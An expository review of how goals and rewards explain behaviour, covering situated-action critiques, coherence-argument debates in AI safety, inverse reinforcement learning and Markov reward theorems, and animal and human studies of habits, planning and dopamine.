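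Agre and Chapman tested a short set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. Three people who didn't know the area got there without difficulty, even though the directions omitted a detour around a fence, named a street that had no sign at that corner, and told the walker to take the first right when a driveway and a car park came before it. The walkers worked out the rest from what they saw on the way. Agre and Chapman see a plan as a resource that people use, along with their surroundings and skills, as they keep deciding what to do next.

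Agre and Chapman also videotaped people playing arcade games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other often did something else first, such as turning right to kill a monster or running past the turning to pick up a prize. Neither player thought the second had disobeyed. This is evidence against the view that plans are programs, but it seems to support explaining behaviour by goals. A right turn can count as part of obeying "Turn left!" only because both players know what the instruction is for.

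### People at a photocopier

Suchman, then an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, takes the argument further in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). She begins with two navigators. The European charts a course before he sails and spends the voyage keeping to it. The navigator from Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and responds to wind, waves, stars and birds as he meets them. He can point to the island at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. Although the Trukese navigator has no plan, his goal is clear from the start.

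Suchman's main study concerned a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system asked what kind of copies the user wanted, chose a plan for the job, and displayed instructions one step at a time. It could detect only a few of the user's actions, such as putting paper in the feeder or closing a cover. Suchman filmed people using it for the first time, some of them in pairs, and compared what they did and said with what the machine could detect.

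Sometimes this was enough, as when two users repeated a job with a different setting and the machine skipped the instructions they had already followed. It skipped them only because a cover was still closed, and it couldn't detect whether there was a document underneath.

In another recording, a user wanted four copies of a three-page document. The machine displayed an instruction to put all her originals in the feeder. She put in only the first page, because she thought she had to repeat the procedure for each page. The machine detected paper in the feeder and displayed the next instruction, so she assumed she had done the right thing. It made four copies of page one. She then replaced page one with page two and waited to start again. Because there was paper in the feeder at the end of a job, the machine kept displaying the instruction to remove the originals. She had already removed page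 one, so nothing more happened.

Suchman blames designers who confuse plans with actions. The recording does show how badly a machine can go wrong when it relies on a plan and registers only a fraction of what someone does. But the user was still acting on a clear plan, which was to repeat the procedure for each page. She therefore put in page two before she had any instruction to do so.

Suchman claims more broadly that plans are mostly accounts that people give before or after they act. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road brakes on purpose, but hasn't planned to. People also often discover what they wanted only when they find it. Someone who goes out for a stroll and finds a good café may say later that she went out for coffee.

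Suchman supports this with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found sensible advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. This is strong evidence that people can find a purpose behind behaviour that has none. It is a good reason to distrust goals that an observer works out afterwards, but not goals that let the observer predict what comes next, which the students could not do because the answers were random.

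Suchman accepts that people act purposefully and that talk of intentions is useful in everyday life. She thinks it is useful because it is vague, since we can state an intention without describing how we will carry it out. But she objects to using it as a scientific explanation. She argues that saying an action accords with a goal only repeats that it was purposeful and leaves open how the person managed it. She is right that a goal doesn't explain the details of an action. A shopping list, for example, doesn't specify which aisle to start in. But it goes too far to say that the goal explains nothing, because the user's wish to copy all three pages explains why she reached for page two instead of doing something unrelated.

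Suchman also compares a plan to a map, which a traveller uses together with the land in front of him. This comparison fits the evidence better than the idea that plans come only before or after action, because a map can change where a traveller goes.

### Goals that form and dissolve

*Open Ended Intelligence*, by David Weinbaum (Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas, is about how an agent comes to want anything. They describe intelligence as the process of self-organisation that forms the agent, whereas most definitions are about how well an existing agent achieves a given goal. They build on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who thought that we should explain how individuals come about rather than take them as given.

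Weaver and Veitas take cognitive development as their model. A newborn baby lacks both the skill to stack cups and the goal of stacking them. The interest in cups develops along with the ability to see, reach and grip, and it may be gone a few months later. On this view, Legg and Hutter's measure starts too late, because much of the intelligent work happens before there is an agent with a goal to score. Weaver and Veitas reject the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals that somebody has fixed in advance, though they don't deny that agents have goals once the agents have formed.

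Enactive writers, who think that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves going, say more about why anything matters to an agent. One of their standard examples is a bacterium that swims towards sugar, which is food only for something that has to eat. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, similarly argues that an organism's chief product is itself, and that it acts for its own purposes because it depends on its environment to survive. The goal of a test belongs to the tester, but the organism may fit the test into its own aims, as when a pupil works hard at an exam to please her parents. Bruiger attributes a tool's intelligence entirely to whoever designs or uses it.

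By this standard, Herbert's intelligence belonged to the people who built it, even though the robot had a body and no central plan. Enactive writers therefore disagree with Brooks more than they might seem to. Brooks built machines without goals, while Bruiger thinks that real agents have goals of their own and that a machine would need them to be an agent.

Bruiger says that intelligence, in biological terms, is the ability to survive, and that every living species is smart enough for its present niche. This gives us no way to say that a crow is more intelligent than a bacterium, and it fits poorly with the fact that some people knowingly risk their lives for a cause. Weaver treats intelligence as self-organisation, but hurricanes and crystals also organise themselves, so the theory has to explain how a growing child differs from them. One answer is that the child comes to make sense of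 her surroundings and act on them, but it is hard to describe how well she does so without mentioning something she is trying to do.

It is fairly easy to describe agents by their goals even when those goals change. Goertzel's measure scores each goal over a limited interval, so an examiner could test a child's cup-stacking during the months when she cares about it. It is harder for this approach to explain how an agent comes by its goals. Bruiger points out that solving a problem is a different skill from finding one worth solving, and a test that supplies the problem measures only the first.

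## Whether goal and reward descriptions can be wrong

A description of an agent's goals is informative only if some behaviour would count against it. Critics raise two formal objections to such descriptions. First, every possible behaviour fits some utility function, so calling an agent a maximiser gives no information about it. Second, no reward function fits certain simple tasks. Both objections can be true because the utility functions can depend on everything that has happened to the agent, while the reward functions can depend only on its current state and action.

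### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose a rat in the two-corner maze turns right and then left, and never finds the cheese. We can still describe it as a perfect maximiser. If $\pi(h)$ is the action that the rat's policy takes after history $h$, let

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rat's own route earns 2, and every other route earns 1 or 0. The same construction works for any policy that doesn't involve chance. (If some actions end the run early, an agent might earn more by departing from the policy once and then collecting 1s for longer. $U$ can prevent this by giving 0 after the first departure.) An agent that acts at random also maximises a utility function, one that gives every history the same number.

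Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in 2018 against a common argument about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning that their choices will look like those of an expected-utility maximiser. This claim rests on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a guaranteed loss. For example, someone might pay a penny to swap Brie for Cheddar, another to swap Cheddar for Edam, and a third to swap Edam for Brie, ending up with the original cheese and three pence less. Many readers concluded that a very capable AI would avoid such losses and therefore pursue goals.

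*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so maximising one doesn't show that an agent is goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches because its motors run on random numbers. Its twitching maximises some utility function, but the robot isn't trying to do anything.

Even the cheese trader might be maximising a utility function. If the function covers whole histories, she may simply like trading. If it depends only on what she owns now, and she started with Brie and ten pence and ended with Brie and seven, then her choices imply that she prefers the second outcome. That is odd but consistent, since she may prefer to be poorer. Her trades count as a mistake only if we also assume that she prefers more money to less, which is a claim about her values that doesn't follow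 from any theorem.

*There are no coherence theorems* draws a related distinction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the standard one in utility theory, shows that a utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Its proof needs no substantive assumptions, but it doesn't show that an agent's preferences will satisfy the axioms. Arguments like the one about the cheese trader are meant to show that they should, but these arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

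Most replies to Shah accept the logic of his argument. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) says he is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he suggests, though its author later lost confidence in the two definitions it uses. The *Comment* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah and argues that there is a pressure towards goals. That claim is weaker than a logical implication, so it is compatible with the observation in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

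Other defenders of coherence arguments reply that the construction ignores where agents come from. Natural selection and AI training both tend to favour agents for the results they achieve. An animal that loved running in circles would waste energy and leave fewer offspring, and a program that did the same would score badly on most tasks. This is a good reason to expect agents to have preferences mostly about outcomes, but it relies on a premise about selection and training that the theorems don't include. Shah agrees that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, so the two sides disagree less about AI than about which argument supports this prediction.

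### Many rewards for one behaviour

If every behaviour fits some utility function, we might hope to narrow the choice by allowing only rewards that depend on the agent's present state. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward of this kind. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the basic theorem, which Ng and Russell proved in 2000. Let the vector $R$ list the reward for arriving at each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that always takes action $a$. Then $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

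$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the long-run value of following $\pi$ from each state. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the move $\pi$ chooses leads to states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other single move would lead to.

Many rewards usually meet this condition. Suppose a rat at a junction can go left to cheese or right to water, and stays wherever it ends up. If it goes left, the theorem implies only that cheese is worth at least as much to it as water. Rewards of 1 for cheese and 0 for water fit, and so do 0.6 and 0.5. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 1, half of all possible pairs fit.

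Amin and Singh separate three reasons for this and regard two of them as superficial. One is that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so no experiment can rule it out, but it also can't be used to predict what the agent will do. The other is that rewards, like utilities, can be rescaled without changing what the agent does. The choice of scale matters no more than whether the agent counts in dollars or cents.

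The remaining reason is that one environment may not give the agent enough different choices, but an experimenter can add more. Suppose we have seen that the rat prefers cheese to water and water to an empty nest. We can set the value of cheese at 1 and the nest at 0, and then we need to find the value of water. We build a maze where one passage always leads to water, and the other leads to cheese half the time and to the nest otherwise. If the rat chooses the water, its value is at least 0.5. We then raise the chance of cheese to 75%, and if the rat now chooses the gamble, the value of water is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each test halves the range, so ten tests give the value to within a thousandth and twenty to within a millionth.

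Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can use a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If the experimenter has only a fixed set of environments, choosing the most informative one at each step does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

The proof assumes that the agent always behaves optimally. A real rat might go the wrong way in the first test, and we would then search the wrong half of the range from that point on. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists other strong assumptions behind the result, including that the agent sees its whole environment and generalises perfectly to new ones. Arghal and colleagues think these are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Some methods,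 such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, allow for random mistakes, but they still need a correct account of how the agent turns rewards into choices. The paper cites Skalse and Abate (2023) on what happens when that account is wrong or the reward is underspecified.

An observer who misjudges an agent's impatience can get its rewards wrong. For example, a rat might choose between a small piece of cheese after 1 step and a large piece, worth twice as much to it, after 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the small piece is worth 0.90 and the large one $2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.70$, so the rat takes the small piece. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude that the large piece is worth at most 9% more to the rat than the small one, when it is actually worth twice as much.

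### What behaviour can rule out

We can't predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its goal alone, because we also need to know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict when the goal is known. The paper assumes that an AI chooses whatever is best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of every decision in the environment where we observed the AI. It then changes the environment and asks which decisions we can rule out.

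In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have healthy blood pressure. A works for one of those two types, and B works for both. Each treatment works for one of the other three types. The AI knows all this. Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. To choose a treatment, the AI needs a belief about how the other three types will respond to each treatment once their blood pressure is healthy, and the data don't settle that.

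Bellot and colleagues give two models that match every observation. In one, A now works for one type in five and B for four in five, so the AI will choose B. In the other, A works for four in five and B for two in five, so it will choose A. The observations show only that B's success rate is between 40 percentage points below A's and 80 above it, so they don't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In the simple case where the AI has no other information about the patient, we can be sure it won't choose A if and only if

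$$P_B(\text{healthy, works}) - P_A(\text{healthy, works}) > P(\text{not healthy}).$$

Here "healthy" refers to blood pressure before the new drug. B's lead is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, far less than the 0.6 of patients whose blood pressure will change. If only 10% of patients had unhealthy blood pressure, the same lead would be enough. So a known goal gives reliable predictions when the new situation resembles ones the agent has often met, and the predictions become less reliable as the situation becomes less familiar. This limit would apply to a rat as well as a medical AI, and it is in addition to any uncertainty about the goal itself. The paper also proves that whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

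### Tasks that no simple reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as its present state and action. Markov rewards are the standard format in reinforcement learning, but they can't specify that a rat should make the same turn at both corners of a maze. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved the general theorem behind this case in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

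Imagine an agent that alternates forever between two rooms, whatever it does. Each room has a red button and a green one, and the task is to press the same colour in both. With rewards $r_1$ in the first room and $r_2$ in the second, a policy that presses $a$ in the first and $b$ in the second is worth

$$V(a,b) = \frac{\gamma\, r_1(a) + \gamma^2 r_2(b)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

A policy's value is the sum of one number for the first room and one for the second. Suppose that always pressing red and always pressing green are both optimal, each with value $M$, so their values add up to $2M$. The values of the two mixed policies, red-green and green-red, are made up of the same four numbers, so they also add up to $2M$. Neither can exceed $M$, the best possible value, so both equal $M$. Any reward that makes both uniform policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too.

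The same sum shows that a trainer can't even make both uniform policies slightly better than both mixed ones. Some other tasks can be expressed under this looser standard. If the task is to press red in at least one room, a reward of 1 for each red press scores the three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one, though always pressing red scores highest.

Abel and colleagues considered three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose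 policies differed more from each other were less likely to have one. Because the tasks were random, the results don't show how often tasks that people care about lack a suitable reward.

Another theorem, which matters more for explanation, is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A trainer may therefore need to know which environment the agent will be in before choosing the reward. The goal "press the same colour in both rooms" means the same thing in any building with two such rooms, so a goal can sometimes summarise what an agent does across environments better than any one reward.

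### The price of memory

Adding memory to the state solves the problem of the two rooms, as it does for the rat's two turns. If the state includes the last button the agent pressed, a trainer can give a reward of 1 whenever the new press matches it. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that automates this kind of repair by converting a problem in which rewards depend on the past into an equivalent one in which they depend only on the state.

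The number of states grows with how much the agent has to remember. Remembering one press doubles it from two to four. Remembering the last ten presses takes 2,048 states and the last twenty about two million, and an agent that learns about each state separately has to learn about all of them. The agent also needs access to the memory. If only the trainer remembers the last press, the agent will find that pressing the same button in the same room sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't.

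Adding memory to the state lets reward descriptions cover more behaviour, but it also makes them explain less. If the state records the agent's entire history, a reward can express any behaviour, just as we could describe the lost rat by giving it a reward of 1 for each wrong turn.

Another option is to use several rewards at once. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that don't involve chance, some combination of Markov rewards picks out that set. For example, suppose one reward gives red 1 in the first room and −1 in the second, and gives green nothing, while a second reward has the opposite signs. If we ignore discounting and require that neither total be negative, both uniform policies pass with totals of 0, and each mixed policy fails on one of the two rewards. (An agent that presses buttons at random also passes on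 average, so the restriction to policies without chance matters.) But the reward hypothesis requires maximising a single number, which this approach doesn't do.

### Which axiom to doubt

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from an agent's preferences over histories and gambles between them, rather than from policies. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. A version of the proof exists in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The four standard axioms are completeness, independence, transitivity (no preferring in circles) and continuity. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

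These four already guarantee a utility for every history. One could define the reward for each event as the change in utility it brings, but working it out might require remembering everything that came before. The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes this need. If $t$ is an event and $h$ is what follows it, the axiom makes the utility of the whole equal to

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

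with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. An earlier event can weaken a preference between two futures or erase it, but never reverse it.

The two rooms violate this axiom, because red is better in the second room after red in the first, but worse after green. Ordinary preferences often violate it too. The last chapter of a novel may be better reading than a magazine article for someone who has read the earlier chapters, and worse for someone who hasn't. Similarly, an agent that wants a steady income may get 0 or 1 by luck today and then choose whichever it didn't get for tomorrow, so that the total is always 1. A memory of earlier events removes the violation in all these cases, so they don't seem to be a deep objection to reward.

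Independence is harder to defend when people set limits. Suppose a rat's owner wants it to get as much food as possible while keeping the chance of a shock at or below 10%. One route gives 5 units of food and no shock, and another gives 10 units with a 20% chance of a shock. The owner prefers the safe route. But suppose a coin toss decides whether the rat takes its route or stays at home with no food and no shock. The risky plan now has a 10% chance of a shock, which is within the limit, and gives an average of 5 units of food, compared with 2.5 for the safe plan. The owner now prefers the risky plan, which violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a similar example and shows that such limits can also violate continuity. A defender of the axioms might reply that a fixed limit is a rough way to express a very large penalty on shocks, and that seems right for many limits.

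Completeness, which rules out incomparable goals, seems to be the most contestable axiom. Consider a woman who can't rank a job abroad against staying near an old friend. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 in salary would make her prefer the job, but it doesn't. A critic could object that she might give up the job with the extra £100 to stay near her friend, then give that up for the job without the £100, and end up £100 worse off. But she can avoid this loss by remembering what she has turned down and refusing anything worse. It is hard to see what mistake she is making. More memory wouldn't give her a reward function either, because she still wouldn't have a ranking of the two options.

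*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* responds to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing having a goal from pursuing it well. This distinction accounts for a gambler who misjudges the odds, but not for the woman, whose difficulty is in the goals themselves.

### What gives a goal description content

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so a useful description of an agent's goals has to do more than fit. It can do this by being much simpler than the behaviour it describes, as in Dennett's test for real patterns. In an environment with ten states and four actions in each, specifying a policy takes 20 bits, but naming the one state that an agent always heads for takes fewer than 4. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do has to specify an action for every state, so it is no simpler than the policy.

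Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn a similar idea into a test. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a reward that is near zero in most places and then find a near-optimal policy for it, and the other is to pick a policy at random. The test measures how much more likely a given policy is to come from the first method than from the second. They generated 10,000 small environments of the size just described, solved half for an optimal policy, and gave the other half random policies. Whether a policy stayed put was the best predictor of which kind it was. Optimal policies tended to keep moving and to pass through states with more ways out. This shows that optimal behaviour for simple rewards looks different from arbitrary behaviour, though it wouldn't identify a particular agent's goal.

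How simple a description is depends on the language it's written in, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, so it also helps to test the goal in new situations. The utility function built from the lost rat's turns can't predict what it will do at a third corner, because we don't know where to put the 1 until the rat has turned. "It wants the cheese" does give a prediction, which the rat's next turn could prove wrong. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model that had to walk to a goal square on a grid. Its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start with the goal, though a list of moves memorised from the first grid would have failed.

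The most informative tests change one thing that matters to the supposed goal. On some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. If it had wanted the key only as a means to reach the goal square, it should have ignored it. "It wants to reach the goal square" was still a good description, but it was wrong about the key, and an observer could measure and correct that error.

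## Whether animals and people act for goals

Psychologists test the goals of animals and people with much the same method Arghal and colleagues used when they removed the locked door. They change how attractive an outcome is, or what an action leads to, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. Rats that always found food at the end made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while a second group that never found food improved only slightly. A third group found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second. On day 11, the experimenters put food at the end for this third group, and on day 12 it made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food from the start.

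One meal couldn't have taught a rat the way through 14 junctions. These rats must have learned much of the layout during the ten days without food, and psychologists call this latent learning because it doesn't show until the animal has a use for it. It is strong evidence against the simplest reward theory, that animals learn only by repeating actions that led to a reward. If leaving the maze was itself a small reward, the theory could explain why even the unfed rats improved a little, but not why the third group improved so much overnight.

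Food still greatly changed the rats' behavior. A goal-directed description fits this well, since the rats seem to have started using what they knew about the maze once it contained something they wanted.

### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food. Or food from earlier presses may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses without expecting anything. Researchers distinguish these possibilities with a procedure called outcome devaluation.

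Researchers first train a rat to press a lever for a certain food. Then, away from the lever, they make that food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by injecting it with lithium chloride after it eats the food, which makes it ill. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses, but the lever no longer delivers food. If it did, the rat could press once, taste the food, and learn from the taste to stop. Without the food, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

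*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports Dickinson's two criteria for a goal-directed action. The animal must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must decide whether to act by judging the outcome against its present needs. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food fails at least one of these criteria, and researchers call its pressing a habit.

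A rat that has been ill might press less for any food, so the experiment needs a control. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson gave every rat two foods, one for pressing the lever and one for free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food. In both of their experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference came from what the rats had learned about the lever.

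Adams reported in 1982 that whether rats act for a goal depends on how much training they have had. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as before. The extra practice seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that pressing becomes a habit when a rat no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less, not because of the number of presses. Well-trained rats lose this experience because they press at a steady rate. Under some reward schedules, the link between pressing rate and reward is weak from the start. Suppose a pellet has a 10% chance of becoming available each second, and then stays available until the next press. A rat that presses once every ten seconds earns about 3.9 pellets a minute. One that presses every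 second earns 6, and pressing three times a second earns no more. Dickinson found that even brief training under a weak relationship like this favours habits.

His explanation helps make sense of some puzzling results. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of studies that replicated Adams's finding, but the finding doesn't always hold. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still pressed less when they had just drunk some, even after at least 100 training sessions. These rats had to press several times for each drink, so pressing faster did earn them more. De Wit and colleagues also report that rats stay goal-directed after long training if they can choose between two actions, perhaps because switching between them keeps reminding the rats what each one does. But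 *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes rats that became insensitive to devaluation within six sessions when the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. A striking cue may be easier to link directly to the press.

Brain damage provides evidence that habits and goal-directed actions have partly separate mechanisms. According to *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, rodents with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay goal-directed even after long training. Damage to the inner part makes habits appear early. Two rats may therefore press the same lever at the same rate when only one is pressing because of what it expects to get. For that rat, the goal is part of what controls the behavior as well as a convenient way for an observer to describe it.

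### People who press for sweets

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty adapted the test for people in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009). Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons for chocolate sweets and corn chips. Each second, there was a 10% chance that a reward would become available. One group trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the other for 96 minutes over three days. Everyone then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the buttons for three minutes, during which no food was delivered.

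The one-day group pressed less for the food they were tired of. The three-day group pressed for it about as much as before, though they rated it no more pleasant than the one-day group did. This looked like the human version of Adams's result, but it came from only 31 people.

De Wit and colleagues then tried to produce habits in five experiments and failed each time. In one, participants pressed a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist before the experimenters unplugged the electrode in front of them. Two others closely copied Tricomi's procedure. The table shows how presses per second changed between the end of training and the test.

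| Experiment | Training | Average presses in training | Change for the food still wanted | Change for the devalued food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 |
| First copy | 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 |
| Second copy | 1 day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 |
| Second copy | 3 days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 |

If longer training had produced habits, the gap in pressing rates between the two foods would have shrunk. In the first replication the gap was 0.66 presses a second after one day and 0.84 after three, and in the second it was 1.41 and 1.39. The second replication ended with a faster test, in which participants knew which snack they were working for and had less than a second to respond to each picture. They pressed on about 22 of 27 occasions for the snack they wanted and on fewer than 3 for the other.

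De Wit and colleagues' procedure differed slightly from the original. They reminded participants each day that they didn't need to press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi's three-day group had last heard this two days before the test. The noise and stress of the scanner may also have made it harder for Tricomi's participants to keep their goals in mind. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people do form habits in these tasks but can easily override them. This is plausible, but devaluation tests alone can't confirm it, because a person who keeps pressing may have a stronger habit or weaker control over it.

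Later researchers had more success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game, and longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. Surprisingly, the players who pressed and won most were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in about an hour, though its first version had to exclude roughly half the participants. Habits also seem easier to find outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

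A goal-directed description therefore fits most of what people do in these experiments, even after thousands of repetitions. It fits the popcorn eaters less well, since their behaviour depended more on the room than on the taste. Asking them why they ate the popcorn might not show whether they had a goal, because people readily find a purpose in their behaviour afterwards, as Suchman stressed.

### Planning and repeating what worked

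Devaluation usually gives a researcher one chance to see whether someone adjusts. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that tests this on every trial. They wanted to separate model-based from model-free choice. In model-based choice, a person works out the best action by using knowledge of what leads to what, while in model-free choice, a person repeats actions that have been rewarded without working out why.

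Each trial has two stages. Suppose the player first picks left or right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, while right does the reverse. Each screen then offers two more options, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly throughout the game, so the player has to keep learning.

The two kinds of player tend to respond differently after picking left, landing on blue by luck, and winning. A model-free player tends to pick left again because left was followed by money. A model-based player tends to switch to right, realising that blue has become more attractive and that right is the better way to get there.

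Suppose every option starts with a value of 0.5, and the win raises the value of the thing that gets the credit to 0.6. For a model-free player, left is now worth 0.6 and right 0.5. A model-based player gives the credit to blue, so right is worth $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.57$ and left is worth 0.53. Daw and colleagues modelled real players as averaging the two:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}(a).$$

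The median $w$ among the 17 participants was 0.39. With that weight, left is worth about 0.57 in the example and right about 0.53, so the player would still lean towards left. The preference would be weaker than after reaching a winning pink screen in the usual way, when the values would be about 0.59 and 0.51.

The 39% is a weight on estimated values, not the share of trials on which people planned, and it varied a lot from person to person. It also doesn't measure how much people are able to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original task gave players no incentive to be model-based, and a player who sees that planning doesn't earn more reward may sensibly save the effort.

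The evidence that model-free choice is the same as habit is poor. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based choice adjusted better to devaluation, while model-free choice made no difference. In the phone game, people who relied more on model-free choice were more goal-directed, while model-based choice was related to neither goal-directed behavior nor habit. Both strategies in Daw's task are ways of earning money, so "she is trying to win money" describes either player well. To predict what she will do after a lucky win on blue, we also need to know how she learns.

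### Dopamine and prediction error

So far, reward has meant food or money, but a reward-directed description of an animal needs a signal inside the animal. The best-known candidate is the firing of dopamine cells, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague connected to a theory of learning in 1997, using recordings from monkeys. When a monkey got a drop of juice it didn't expect, the cells fired a burst. After a light had come before the juice many times, they fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

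Schultz and his colleagues explained this with the reward prediction error, which engineers also use to train software:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, $V(s)$ is the total reward the animal expected before, $V(s')$ is the total it expects from now on, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the juice has a value of 1 and we ignore discounting, the error is 1 when the juice is a surprise. Once the monkey has learned that juice follows the light, its expected reward rises from 0 to 1 when the light comes on, so the error at that moment is 1. The error is then 0 if the juice arrives as expected and −1 if it doesn't come. The monkey learns by adjusting $V$ by a fraction of each error until the errors disappear.

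The signal also depends on what the animal wants at the time. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of food or sucrose and then choose between them. Dopamine release fell for whichever the rats had just eaten, and returned to normal when they were hungry again. The signal fits preferences about risk as well. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* compared two gambles that both paid 0.65 ml of juice on average, one ranging from 0.5 to 0.8 ml and the other from 0.1 to 1.2 ml. A simulated learner trained on the animals' dopamine responses gave the riskier gamble a higher value, which matched the animals' choices.

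This is good evidence that something like a common scale of reward guides learning, but it doesn't follow that animals act to increase their dopamine. A rat whose meals are perfectly predictable has no prediction errors, but it still goes to eat. The error seems to change what an animal does next time without being the animal's goal.

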